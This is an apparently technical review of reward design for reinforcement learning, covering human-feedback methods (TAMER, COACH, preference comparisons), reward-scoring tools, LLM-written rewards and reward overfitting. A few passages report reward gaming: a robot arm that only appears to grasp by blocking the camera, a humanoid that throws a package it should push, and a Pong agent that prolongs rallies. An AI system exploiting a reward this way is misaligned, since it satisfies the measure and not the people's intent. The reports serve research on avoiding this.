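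### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, treat a judgement as a label on what the agent has just done. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the trainer will approve of action a in state s. At every step:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval.
2. The trainer may press a key for "good" or "bad", which gives a positive or negative number h.
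3. If the trainer pressed a key, the program moves the prediction towards h. If not, it changes nothing, because the trainer may be looking away or may have finished.

In the simplest case, with a separate prediction for each action and a step size α, the update is

$$\hat H \leftarrow \hat H + \alpha\,(h - \hat H)$$

Suppose the ball-carrying agent has reached the line on the floor, and the predictions are 0.4 for walking on and 0.1 for throwing. The agent walks on, and the trainer presses "bad" (h = −1). With α = 0.5, the prediction for walking on drops to −0.3, so the agent throws the next time it reaches the line. Disapproval also makes the agent explore here, because it lowers the prediction for the highest-rated action below that of another.

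The agent considers only immediate approval and doesn't add up future rewards. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone explain that an attentive trainer has already taken an action's consequences into account. The agent therefore has no value estimates that could go out of date when the trainer's wishes change. But the trainer has to judge the long-term effects of each action, because the agent doesn't estimate them. If the trainer disapproves only when the agent reaches a line it shouldn't cross, that does little to correct the turn it made towards the line 30 steps earlier.

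In some tasks, people also react too slowly to judge each action separately. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to leave a valley, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone therefore spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before it.

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained agents to play Tetris. After each trainer had done two practice runs, the agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. One program that learned without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines, but the best programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspect that the simple learning rule, rather than the trainers, limited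 the agents' performance. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned ordinary learner for the first five episodes and were about level with it afterwards.

### COACH: treating praise as an advantage

A trainer who has praised the same good move many times tends to stop. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that feedback depends on the learner's current skill, because people respond to improvement. Their algorithm, COACH, treats a signal as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy usually does:

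$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

V(s) is the average of the expected total reward Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might choose. Once the agent always throws, V(s) equals the expected total reward for throwing, so the advantage of throwing is zero. The trainer can then stop giving feedback without causing the agent to unlearn the behavior.

COACH needs neither a reward function nor value estimates, because the trainer's signal f changes the policy directly:

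$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy π, and the gradient is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it the other way.

Suppose the policy consists of one preference for running and one for throwing, converted into probabilities by a softmax, and it runs in 95 per cent of episodes. Under this update, praise for a throw shifts the preferences 19 times as far as equally strong criticism of a run. A trainer who will give only a few judgements should therefore wait for a throw and praise it.

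MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a games controller to give signals of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, so these results show what an expert can do.

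TAMER learned only three of the five behaviours, and it kept forgetting earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer pressed "good" many times in quick succession while the robot stayed still near the ball, and the presses added up to a high score. Later, with both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer praised it once, but it then drove forward. TAMER had treated the single press as a lower score for staying, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for driving. In COACH, any praise makes an action more likely.

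COACH's weakness is that it produces only a trained policy, so someone who wants to teach a second robot has to start again. TAMER, by contrast, produces a predictor of approval that can guide the agent after the trainer has left.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

TAMER and COACH both need a person who watches continuously and reacts within a second or so. Preference learning asks for less. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, three processes run side by side:

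- The policy acts and trains on rewards from a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict human judgements.
- A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which is better, that they are equally good or that they can't be compared.
- The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model gives every step a reward, and the sum over a clip is the clip's score, R. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

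$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\sum \log P(\text{the choice the person made})$$

A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random. They also train several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and ask people about the pairs the models disagree on most. In some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

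### Teaching the thrower by comparison

Suppose each clip shows one whole attempt by the ball-throwing agent, either a run that delivers the ball, a throw that hits or a throw that misses. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the score for a miss to 0. People choose a hit over a run nine times in ten, so a hit scores ln 9, or about 2.2, more than a run. The agent's behaviour then depends on how people compare a successful run with a missed throw.

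| Run against missed throw | Score of a run | Score of a hit | Throwing wins if the hit rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer the run 8 times in 10 | 1.39 | 3.58 | 0.39 |
| People are evenly split | 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| People prefer the miss 8 times in 10 | −1.39 | 0.81 | Throwing always wins |

In the top row, a beginner that hits one throw in twenty gets an average reward of 0.18 from throwing and 1.39 from running, so it keeps running even though people clearly prefer hits to runs. In the bottom row, throwing has the higher average reward from the start. Ten comparisons of each kind could produce either result in this toy model, though a neural network learning from video would need many more. People can stop the running early only if they prefer a failed attempt by the right method to a success by the wrong one, and some may not.

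Old comparisons can slow the correction. Suppose people had chosen the run over a miss 40 times before anyone objected to running. If they now choose the miss ten times, the count is 40 to 10 in favour of the run, as in the top row. Unless the designer deletes the old comparisons, people would have to choose the miss more than 40 times in total to put it ahead.

Even when the agent starts throwing, the designer can't see from the learned reward why running with the ball scores badly. Whenever the agent runs in the clips, it crosses the line, holds the ball for a long time and keeps it out of the air, and the network may have learned to penalise any of these. An agent that steps over the line and tosses the ball the last half metre might score as well as one that throws properly. The designer would have to collect comparisons of that behaviour too, whereas they could check a written penalty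 for crossing the line by reading it.

The size of a score is also misleading, because a lead of 2.2 measures how consistently people choose hits and not how much they care. If they chose hits every time, the formula would push the lead towards infinity. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), prevent this by training the model as though a fraction ε of the choices had gone the other way, which limits the lead to

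$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

If everyone chose hits over runs and the other comparisons stayed as in the top row, the break-even hit rate would be 0.32 with ε = 0.1 and 0.23 with ε = 0.01. The technical setting ε would therefore partly determine when the agent starts throwing.

In practice, people compare short clips of equal length, so their judgements can't determine the reward's overall level. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step raises both clips' scores by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged. But if a run takes 40 steps and a throw takes 5, the run gains 3.5 points more than the throw. Christiano and colleagues therefore set the average reward to zero.

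### The backflip and other early results

The best-known result from 2017 is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In that time, the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a reward function that the team spent two hours writing, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended mainly on height. It also produced a backflip, but the team considered it much less elegant. The researchers themselves gave the feedback for the learned version, so the comparison is only an illustration.

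They also tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Contractors who didn't know the method supplied most of the comparisons, but each result with human feedback came from a single training run.

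People can also reward behaviour that only looks right. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so it appeared to be holding the object.

### Later experiments with human trainers

For *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no training in the method or the tasks. Each rated an agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale while the agent played. The games were bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze and hide-and-seek. After ten minutes, a network trained on the person's ratings took over the rating.

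In the two maze games, agents guided by a human trainer had success rates up to 30 per cent higher than the same learner without one, and they reached that learner's level in half the time. In bowling, the gain was slight. But Zhang and colleagues added the human ratings to the games' own rewards, so their study supports using human judgement to supplement those rewards, not to replace them. A version of TAMER that relied on human ratings alone did much worse in the maze games, though this may be partly because it also ignored future rewards.

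In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the same people's ratings to build better reward models for use after the trainer leaves. Ratings of similar behaviour varied widely over a session, probably because people expected more as the agent improved. Ji and Chen therefore compared ratings only within windows of ten clips (about five seconds), which gave 45 comparisons per window, and treated small differences as ties. They also trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people and combined the models by voting.

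The individual models beat GUIDE in all three games with ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on tests of skills such as mental rotation. With ratings from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Voting gave the best results for both groups and, in the two maze games, beat a detailed reward written by experts. This is good evidence that pooled judgements can work better than a hand-written reward, at least in small games.

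The number of comparisons needed for a new skill has also fallen. Bai and colleagues taught simulated robots four skills, including Hopper's backflip, with 50 human comparisons per skill. However, they show the results only as pictures and videos, and a program supplied the comparisons in their main tests of live training. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let people sort clips into groups and compare whole groups at once. They used this tool to teach Hopper a double backflip in 34 minutes. The session produced 1,032 preferences, though one judgement about two groups counts as several.

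Ten people who use reinforcement learning at work also trained Hopper to move forward. Everyone tried both the new tool and ordinary pairwise comparisons, giving feedback in seven three-minute rounds, each followed by about two minutes of retraining. The new tool yielded 86.7 per cent more preferences in the same time. Judged by the task's true reward, 10.8 per cent of its preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent for pairwise comparisons. The average final reward was 1,043 with the new tool and 648 with pairwise comparisons, but with only ten people this difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the new tool more tiring.

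Studies with real people are still fairly rare. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024, in which fewer than half had been tested with people other than their authors. In the paper's own study, eight people rated a fixed set of clips, and they often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores under the task's written reward. They may have noticed qualities that the written reward left out, which would support the case for human judgement, or their ratings may have been noisy.

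*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) deals more directly with missing terms. In its user study, a robot must carry a mug of coffee without tipping it, while staying close to the table and away from a person and a laptop. The robot's initial reward leaves either the laptop or the person underspecified. Participants answer ten comparisons for each case, chosen to expose the gap, and the program updates its estimate of the reward after every answer. Some participants also get an explanation identifying the underspecified feature. The explanation may help them answer, but someone must already know which feature is underspecified to provide it.

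### Why the Pong agent stopped trying to win

All these methods could collect their judgements first and train afterwards. Christiano and colleagues tried this by gathering comparisons only at the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. With 3,300 comparisons spread over the whole run, the agent matched or came close to one trained on the game's score. In both cases a program made the comparisons from that score, so human error cannot explain the rallies.

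DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* attributes the failure to the reward model. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to estimate their reward. Some estimates are too high, and training steers the agent towards those situations because their predicted reward is highest. The errors therefore do more damage than random ones would.

Early in training, a Pong agent probably loses most points. Comparisons from that stage can teach the reward model that losing is bad, but they contain little about winning, so the model scores a long rally about as high as anything. If comparisons continue, someone soon sees a rally next to a winning shot and chooses the shot. The ball-throwing agent could fail in the same way if people judged it only while it could run but not throw, because its reward model would have almost no information about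 good throws.

The Pong result supports continued evaluation because each round of training produces behaviour that the earlier judgements did not cover. It is a striking example, but it does not show how often frozen reward models fail. Fixed comparisons can work well when the agent also learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot explore beyond it. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained this way on human comparisons scored 75.5 on average, against 78.6 with comparisons from a program that knew the true reward. The agents in *Pref-GUIDE* kept improving for up to 50 minutes after their trainers left, although their early training also included the games' own rewards.

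Continued evaluation takes a person's time for as long as the agent is still changing. Simple ratings of good or bad take little effort, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that each one carries little information, so the agent needs more of them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds that a physical robot may endanger its users or damage itself while it explores. A safety filter would reduce that risk, but it would also hide the behaviour that people need to see to object to it. For this reason, participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* judged simulated movements instead of a real robot's.

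## The case for keeping the reward fixed and shortening the cycle

By keeping the reward unchanged throughout each run, designers can avoid hours of live watching and policies that have learned from several different rewards. They then make all corrections between runs, and can make them sooner by shortening each cycle. In the earlier example with three faults, finish and revise took 40 hours because it needed four runs of ten hours each. If one hour were enough to test a reward, the same four versions would take four hours.

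A fixed reward is also easier to study. If the policy carries the ball instead of throwing it, the designer can read the one formula it was trained on and work out why. The designer can compare two rewards by training a new policy on each under the same conditions, and another team can reuse the better one on a different robot. But this works only if the designer records the reward and the training settings in full. Of the ten papers on self-driving that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and length of a time step.

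A designer can shorten the cycle by checking a reward against stored human judgements, testing it with a planner that needs no training, having a language model rewrite it, or discarding bad candidates before training.

### Scoring a reward against stored preferences

The cheapest test needs no agent. Suppose an expert has watched pairs of recorded attempts and chosen the better one in each pair. A proposed reward function ranks the same attempts, because the designer can add up the rewards along each recording. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how well the two rankings agree. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, state by state and action by action. The formula is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

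$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's opinion. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose an expert on the ball-throwing task ranks four recordings from best to worst: a throw that hits, a throw that misses, a run that delivers the ball, and 40 steps of standing still. With the rewards used so far, a hit returns 9.5, a miss −0.5, and standing still −4. A run returns 6 − c, where c is the penalty for crossing the line.

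| Penalty c | Return from a run | Order under the reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Hit, run, miss, still | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | Hit, run, miss, still | 0.67 |
| 6.5 | −0.5 | Hit, run and miss level, still | 0.91 |
| 7 | −1 | Hit, miss, run, still | 1 |
| 11 | −5 | Hit, miss, still, run | 0.67 |

Four recordings make six pairs. In the top row, the reward ranks five pairs in the same order as the expert and reverses the pair of a run and a miss, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6. A designer could find c = 7 this way in a few minutes, without training anything.

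The coefficient in the table counts disagreements regardless of whether they affect the agent's choice. Penalties of 0 and 11 both score 0.67, but a beginner learns to run with no penalty and to throw with a penalty of 11, because its throws still return 0 on average, more than running or standing still. The coefficient is also the same for penalties of 0 and 3, although throwing becomes the highest-reward action at a much lower hit rate with a penalty of 3.

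An expert can also rank mixtures of outcomes. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car's reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward function ranks that driver above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car, and this one disagreement lowers the coefficient to 0.67. Knox and colleagues looked for the same fault with their break-even test.

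Harmless edits to the reward do not affect the score. Muslimani and colleagues proved that the score stays the same when the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number. Adding a potential-based hint also leaves the score unchanged, as long as the attempts in each pair start under the same conditions.

The recordings have to be varied, because a set of only throws can't show how the reward scores running. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting them from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the grid world with food and water, 12 recordings gave nearly the same results as 1,200. But a designer who has never seen the agent run with the ball is unlikely to have a recording of it. The test works best on faults that have already appeared somewhere, so it can reduce the number of training runs but can't replace them all.

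### Eleven practitioners tune a lunar lander

In their first user study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for that grid world. The practitioners picked the better reward 65 per cent of the time from the formulas alone and 93 per cent with the coefficient. These figures don't reflect the effort of ranking the recordings.

Choosing between two rewards is easier than writing one, so in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune a reward themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward has eight weights, for things such as progress towards the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. The participants watched 15 of these pairs and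 then adjusted the weights to match the expert's preferences.

After every adjustment, all participants immediately saw the new return for each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers trained agents only after the session, five for each final reward.

Six people saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The six also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. They made 44 adjustments each on average, against 50 in the other group. That many adjustments are practical only because none required training an agent. In the grid-world study by Booth and colleagues, where trying out a reward did require training one, people managed about four.

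The individual results are much less tidy than the averages:

| Coefficient of the final reward | Participant saw the coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

One person accounts for the entire 20 per cent average in the group without the coefficient. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but one more success among those five people would have doubled their average. All the rewards that scored below 0.5 failed, and the three with the highest scores worked reasonably well. Between 0.6 and 0.7, the coefficient did not predict which rewards would work.

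The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It ranks finished attempts fairly well, but a beginner that always crashes gets zero whatever it does, which probably explains why agents trained on it reached the pad so rarely. The coefficient measures only whether a reward ranks behaviour correctly, so a reward can score well even if agents struggle to learn from it.

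Because tuning by hand was still laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program find the weights. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this because it changes only when two clips swap places, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect. They replaced it with a smooth approximation and minimised

$$1 - \text{the average of } y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two clips, α sets how sharply the curve rises, and y is 1 if the expert chose the first clip and −1 otherwise. From the 148 judged pairs, this method produced weights that led to pad landings in 70 per cent of attempts. The usual loss for preference learning, which Christiano and colleagues used, gave 50 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant. The result is still a fixed reward with eight weights that anyone can read, unlike a neural network reward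 model.

The two losses differed more in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the program had to learn how much weight to give progress along the track. It settled on 7.0 with the new loss and 0.5 with the usual one, and the resulting agents' best laps averaged 271 and 278 seconds, respectively. The standard reward, which has a weight of 1.0, led to an average of 276 seconds. Muslimani and colleagues traced the gap to pairs that the reward ranked wrongly. Under the usual loss, these pairs produced large corrections that cancelled out those from other pairs. They have little effect under the new loss because its tanh curve flattens for such pairs.

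### Replacing training with a planner

A designer who wants to see behaviour and not just a score normally has to train a policy first. If a good simulator is available, a planner can remove that step. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, combined a planner with the language model GPT-4, so that people could change a robot's reward by typing instructions. Each reward has the form

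$$R = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Every r measures the gap between what the robot is doing and a target ψ, such as the difference between its actual and desired body height. The function n turns this gap into a smooth penalty that is lowest when the gap is zero, and w is the penalty's weight. The system's developers write a general set of these terms once. GPT-4 then first expands the user's instruction into a detailed description of the movement, then turns that description into code that sets the weights and targets.

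The planner, MuJoCo MPC, uses this reward directly. At each control step it searches in simulation for a sequence of actions with a high total reward. The robot carries out the action for the current moment, and the planner starts again from the resulting state. A change to the reward therefore affects the robot's movements almost at once, so the user can watch, type a correction and see its effect.

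Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a many-jointed hand. It reliably completed 90 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for a system in which the language model could only combine ready-made skills. The four-legged robot learned nothing in advance, yet it could stand on its hind legs or do a moonwalk. The researchers also used the method on a real robot arm.

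A planner and a learning agent can behave differently under the same reward. Under the ball-throwing agent's original reward, with no line on the floor, a planner that searches ten steps ahead can simulate many five-step throws and pick one that hits. A run takes 40 steps and earns nothing within the first ten, so the planner never chooses it. The designer sees a good throw and concludes that the reward works. An agent trained on that reward would still learn to run, because its early throws miss. Planner-based testing is most useful when the planner will also control the finished robot.

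### Language models that write and revise reward code

Writing code for a new reward also takes time, and several systems now leave this to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of such a system, Eureka, on a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and Eureka trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model a record of how each of its components, such as reaching or pressing, had changed during training, which the model used to write a revised version.

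Two related systems keep the reward fixed while a policy trains on it and can draw on human judgement between runs. In the interactive version of Text2Reward, a person watches videos of the trained policy and describes in ordinary language what is wrong, and the language model revises the reward code. In REvolve, designed for tasks such as driving, people compare videos of policies trained on different rewards. Their choices determine which rewards the system keeps, and the language model receives their written criticisms.

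Eureka's figures can miss a fault that would be obvious on video. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that has to push a package to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw it there instead. The task counts as a success once the package arrives, so the success rate didn't reveal the problem.

Their own system, RDA, uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to examine the trained policies. They illustrate a revision with the same task:

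1. The instruction is to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the target. The model divides this into four subtasks: walk to the package, stand behind it, contact it and push it.
2. The model writes several reward functions, each with one component per subtask, and RDA trains a policy on each.
3. The model examines videos of every policy and scores each subtask from 0 to 1, with a reason. In one case it gives 0.8 because the humanoid comes near the package but does not get behind it.
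4. A summary of all the attempts identifies the recurring fault, which is that the humanoid keeps throwing the package instead of pushing it gently.
5. The model changes the subtask "contact the package" to "maintain contact", and then revises the code by changing weights or adding terms. RDA trains new policies on the new rewards.

The original subtask left out the same kind of detail as the reward for the ball-throwing agent. It required contact with the package, so a humanoid that picked up the package and threw it would still meet the requirement.

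On four whole-body humanoid tasks, policies from RDA followed the instructions more closely than those from Eureka and succeeded about as often. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, both systems did well and clearly beat human-written rewards. However, Lee and colleagues used another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, to measure how closely policies followed the instructions. If the two models miss the same faults, this comparison makes RDA look better than it is.

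These systems save the designer's time but use a great deal of computing. For a humanoid task, RDA trains eight policies in each of five rounds, or 40 in total. With enough machines to train eight at once, the designer waits for five consecutive runs. A designer who needed only four versions of the reward without RDA would train four policies instead of 40 and wait slightly less, although most of the wait with RDA needs no supervision.

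### Discarding bad candidates first

A quick check before training can avoid some unnecessary training runs. CARD, another system that BIRD describes, writes one reward per round and keeps recordings from earlier policies. Before training on a new reward, it checks whether that reward ranks the successful recordings above the failed ones. If it doesn't, CARD skips the training and revises the reward.

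The check resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient but uses success and failure instead of an expert's preferences. This makes it fully automatic but dependent on how success is defined. If success means that the ball reaches the target, a recording of the runner counts as a success. The original reward then passes the check, because it ranks both running and hitting above missing. The check would expose the missing term only if a person labeled the run as a failure.

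A check can also be too easy to pass. BIRD tested one that rejected a reward unless it scored an expert demonstration higher than random movement. It rejected none of about 600 candidates. Current language models evidently avoid mistakes that crude, so a useful check has to test finer distinctions.

### What helped when every method had the same budget

Until recently, it was hard to tell which of these methods worked best, because their developers had used different tasks, language models and amounts of training. BIRD, a Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design, compares Eureka, REvolve, RDA, CARD and two others, RF-Agent and R*, in one framework on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every method trained 40 policies per search except CARD, which trained four.

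REvolve did best overall, and RDA beat it only on the humanoid tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest. The version of REvolve in this comparison ranked rewards by the tasks' own scores instead of human preferences, so its success does not show that human preferences help. CARD used about a tenth as much simulated experience as the others and did worse, but by less than the researchers expected. On one of the two groups of tasks where they tried CARD, its check passed every reward, so the saving there came from training one candidate per round instead of eight.

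The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off in Eureka, RDA and CARD, using nine tasks and five repetitions. Only four clearly helped:

- judging a reward by the policy that scored highest on it at any point in training, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by how often the policy succeeds at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

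Warm starts gave no clear improvement in the study. A warm start trains on a new reward from the best policy so far instead of from random weights, so by the fifth round a warm-started policy could have had five times as much training as one that started from scratch. This is the closest thing in the study to keeping a policy after an edit, so the result weakens the argument for carrying a policy over to save time. It doesn't settle the matter, because the study compared scores after a fixed amount of training, not the time needed to reach a particular score. The result also averages over tasks, so a warm start may help on some of them.

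ROSKA, another method in the framework, starts each new policy from a blend of the previous best policy and random weights. Short trial runs determine the proportions. BIRD's comparison did not include ROSKA.

A separate experiment tested whether feedback between rounds matters. The researchers had Eureka generate 16 candidates per task, either in a single round without feedback or in several rounds with it. The single round did worst on three of the ten tasks, including inserting a peg and opening a drawer, while the arrangement made little difference on the other seven. Feedback therefore seems to help mainly when the first attempts do not already solve the task. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the reward's weights and seldom changed its structure.

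The researchers finally combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall. They had tried only 24 combinations and expect a longer search to do better. A high score does not guarantee the intended behaviour, since some of the highest-scoring policies looked unnatural to the two researchers who rated the videos.

### Fitting the reward to the learner

Faster cycles allow a designer to try more rewards, which makes it more likely that the best-scoring one suits only the training set-up in use. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting and define it by comparing two rewards. Let M be the true measure of success, D₁ the learning set-up that the designer used, and D a wider range of set-ups with other algorithms, settings and environments. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

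$$M_{D_1}(r_1) > M_{D_1}(r_2) \quad\text{but}\quad M_D(r_1) < M_D(r_2)$$

Their grid-world experiments suggest that this is common. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from 0.25 to 0.05 changed the ranking of rewards almost as much as changing the discount factor had (a rank correlation of 0.11). Booth and colleagues then took 107 rewards written by people in their study, all valid in the easier layouts of the grid, and trained agents on each with four different algorithms. The correlations between the algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm spent about 232,000 of a million time steps not hungry, compared with 107 steps for agents trained with A2C.

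Booth and colleagues also trained new agents on every reward that the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. They looked at 22 people who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had also tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One participant tried a reward that kept a DDQN agent fed for 138,092 steps but submitted one that kept the agent fed for 1,031.

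The 68 per cent probably overstates the problem. Someone who tried five rewards was counted as overfitting if any of the other four beat their final choice in even one of three comparisons. The scores also cover the whole of training, so a reward that produces the right behaviour slowly scores worse than one that produces it quickly. All the evidence comes from one small grid world. But the near-zero correlations are hard to dismiss, because they do not depend on how overfitting is counted.

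Shortening the cycle does not by itself prevent a designer from overfitting the reward to the training algorithm. A designer who tests 40 rewards with one algorithm has more chances to pick one that happens to suit that algorithm than a designer who tests four. BIRD provides some indirect evidence. It measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward supplied with the task, on a scale where 0 means that the two have the same best policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. Among 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in one and rose in ten. The policies were improving while the rewards generally moved no closer to the reference. This is consistent with overfitting, but the reference is not the only correct reward for a task, and BIRD did not retrain the winning rewards with a different algorithm.

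The other ways of shortening the cycle can also produce an overfitted reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient involves no learning algorithm, so using it cannot overfit a reward to a particular algorithm. But a designer who makes 44 adjustments while looking at the same few clips may end up with weights that suit only those clips. Similarly, a reward tuned with a planner may suit only that planner.

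If shorter cycles cut training to a tenth of the time, the designer can test every reward with three different algorithms and still spend 70 per cent less time on training. The environment should vary as well. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) used a program to choose the environments in which a designer would test the next version of a driving reward. In simulated design sessions, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or picking those that looked difficult. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward caused the car to crash.

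Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. One specifies the real task and stays fixed, while the designer can freely adjust the other to suit the learning algorithm. The designer can then use the fixed version to evaluate every trained policy, whichever reward it learned from. For the ball-throwing agent, the fixed version would have to require a throw from behind the line, which the designer realised only after watching the agent run.

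## What a person can detect in an unfinished run

The time saved by live evaluation depends on t, the amount of training before a fault becomes visible. The earlier time estimates assume that the person notices the fault as soon as it is visible and doesn't mistake other behaviour for a fault. In practice, odd behaviour early in a run may be a step towards the right behaviour, a serious fault may not show on video, and some faults begin only after the agent becomes skilled.

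### A humanoid that walked before it threw

*Catch & Carry* (Merel, Tunyasuvunakool et al., 2020) trained a simulated humanoid to catch a ball and toss it into a bucket. An episode ended with a negative reward if the ball touched the ground or the humanoid fell over. Once the ball reached the humanoid, every time step earned a small reward that grew as the ball got closer to the bucket. Each time step with the ball at the bottom of the bucket earned a larger reward.

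The small reward led the humanoid to walk to the bucket, where it learned to drop the ball in. It then learned to release the ball sooner by throwing it, because this started the bucket reward earlier.

Someone watching partway through the run would have seen an agent walk to the target and put the ball down, much as in the ball-carrying example. If that person had banned walking, the humanoid could still have stood holding the ball and collected the small reward at every step. Its first throws from that distance would mostly have missed, and every miss would have ended the episode with a penalty. It would probably have learned to keep holding the ball and might never have scored in the bucket.

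This is a prediction based on the reward, since Merel and colleagues did not train a humanoid under such a ban. Their humanoid also had help that most agents lack, because it controlled its body through a module trained on motion capture of a person, including some ball tossing. Without that module, and with more than ten times as much training, the humanoid still got the ball into the bucket but never caught it. It consistently used its back as a paddle across several runs.

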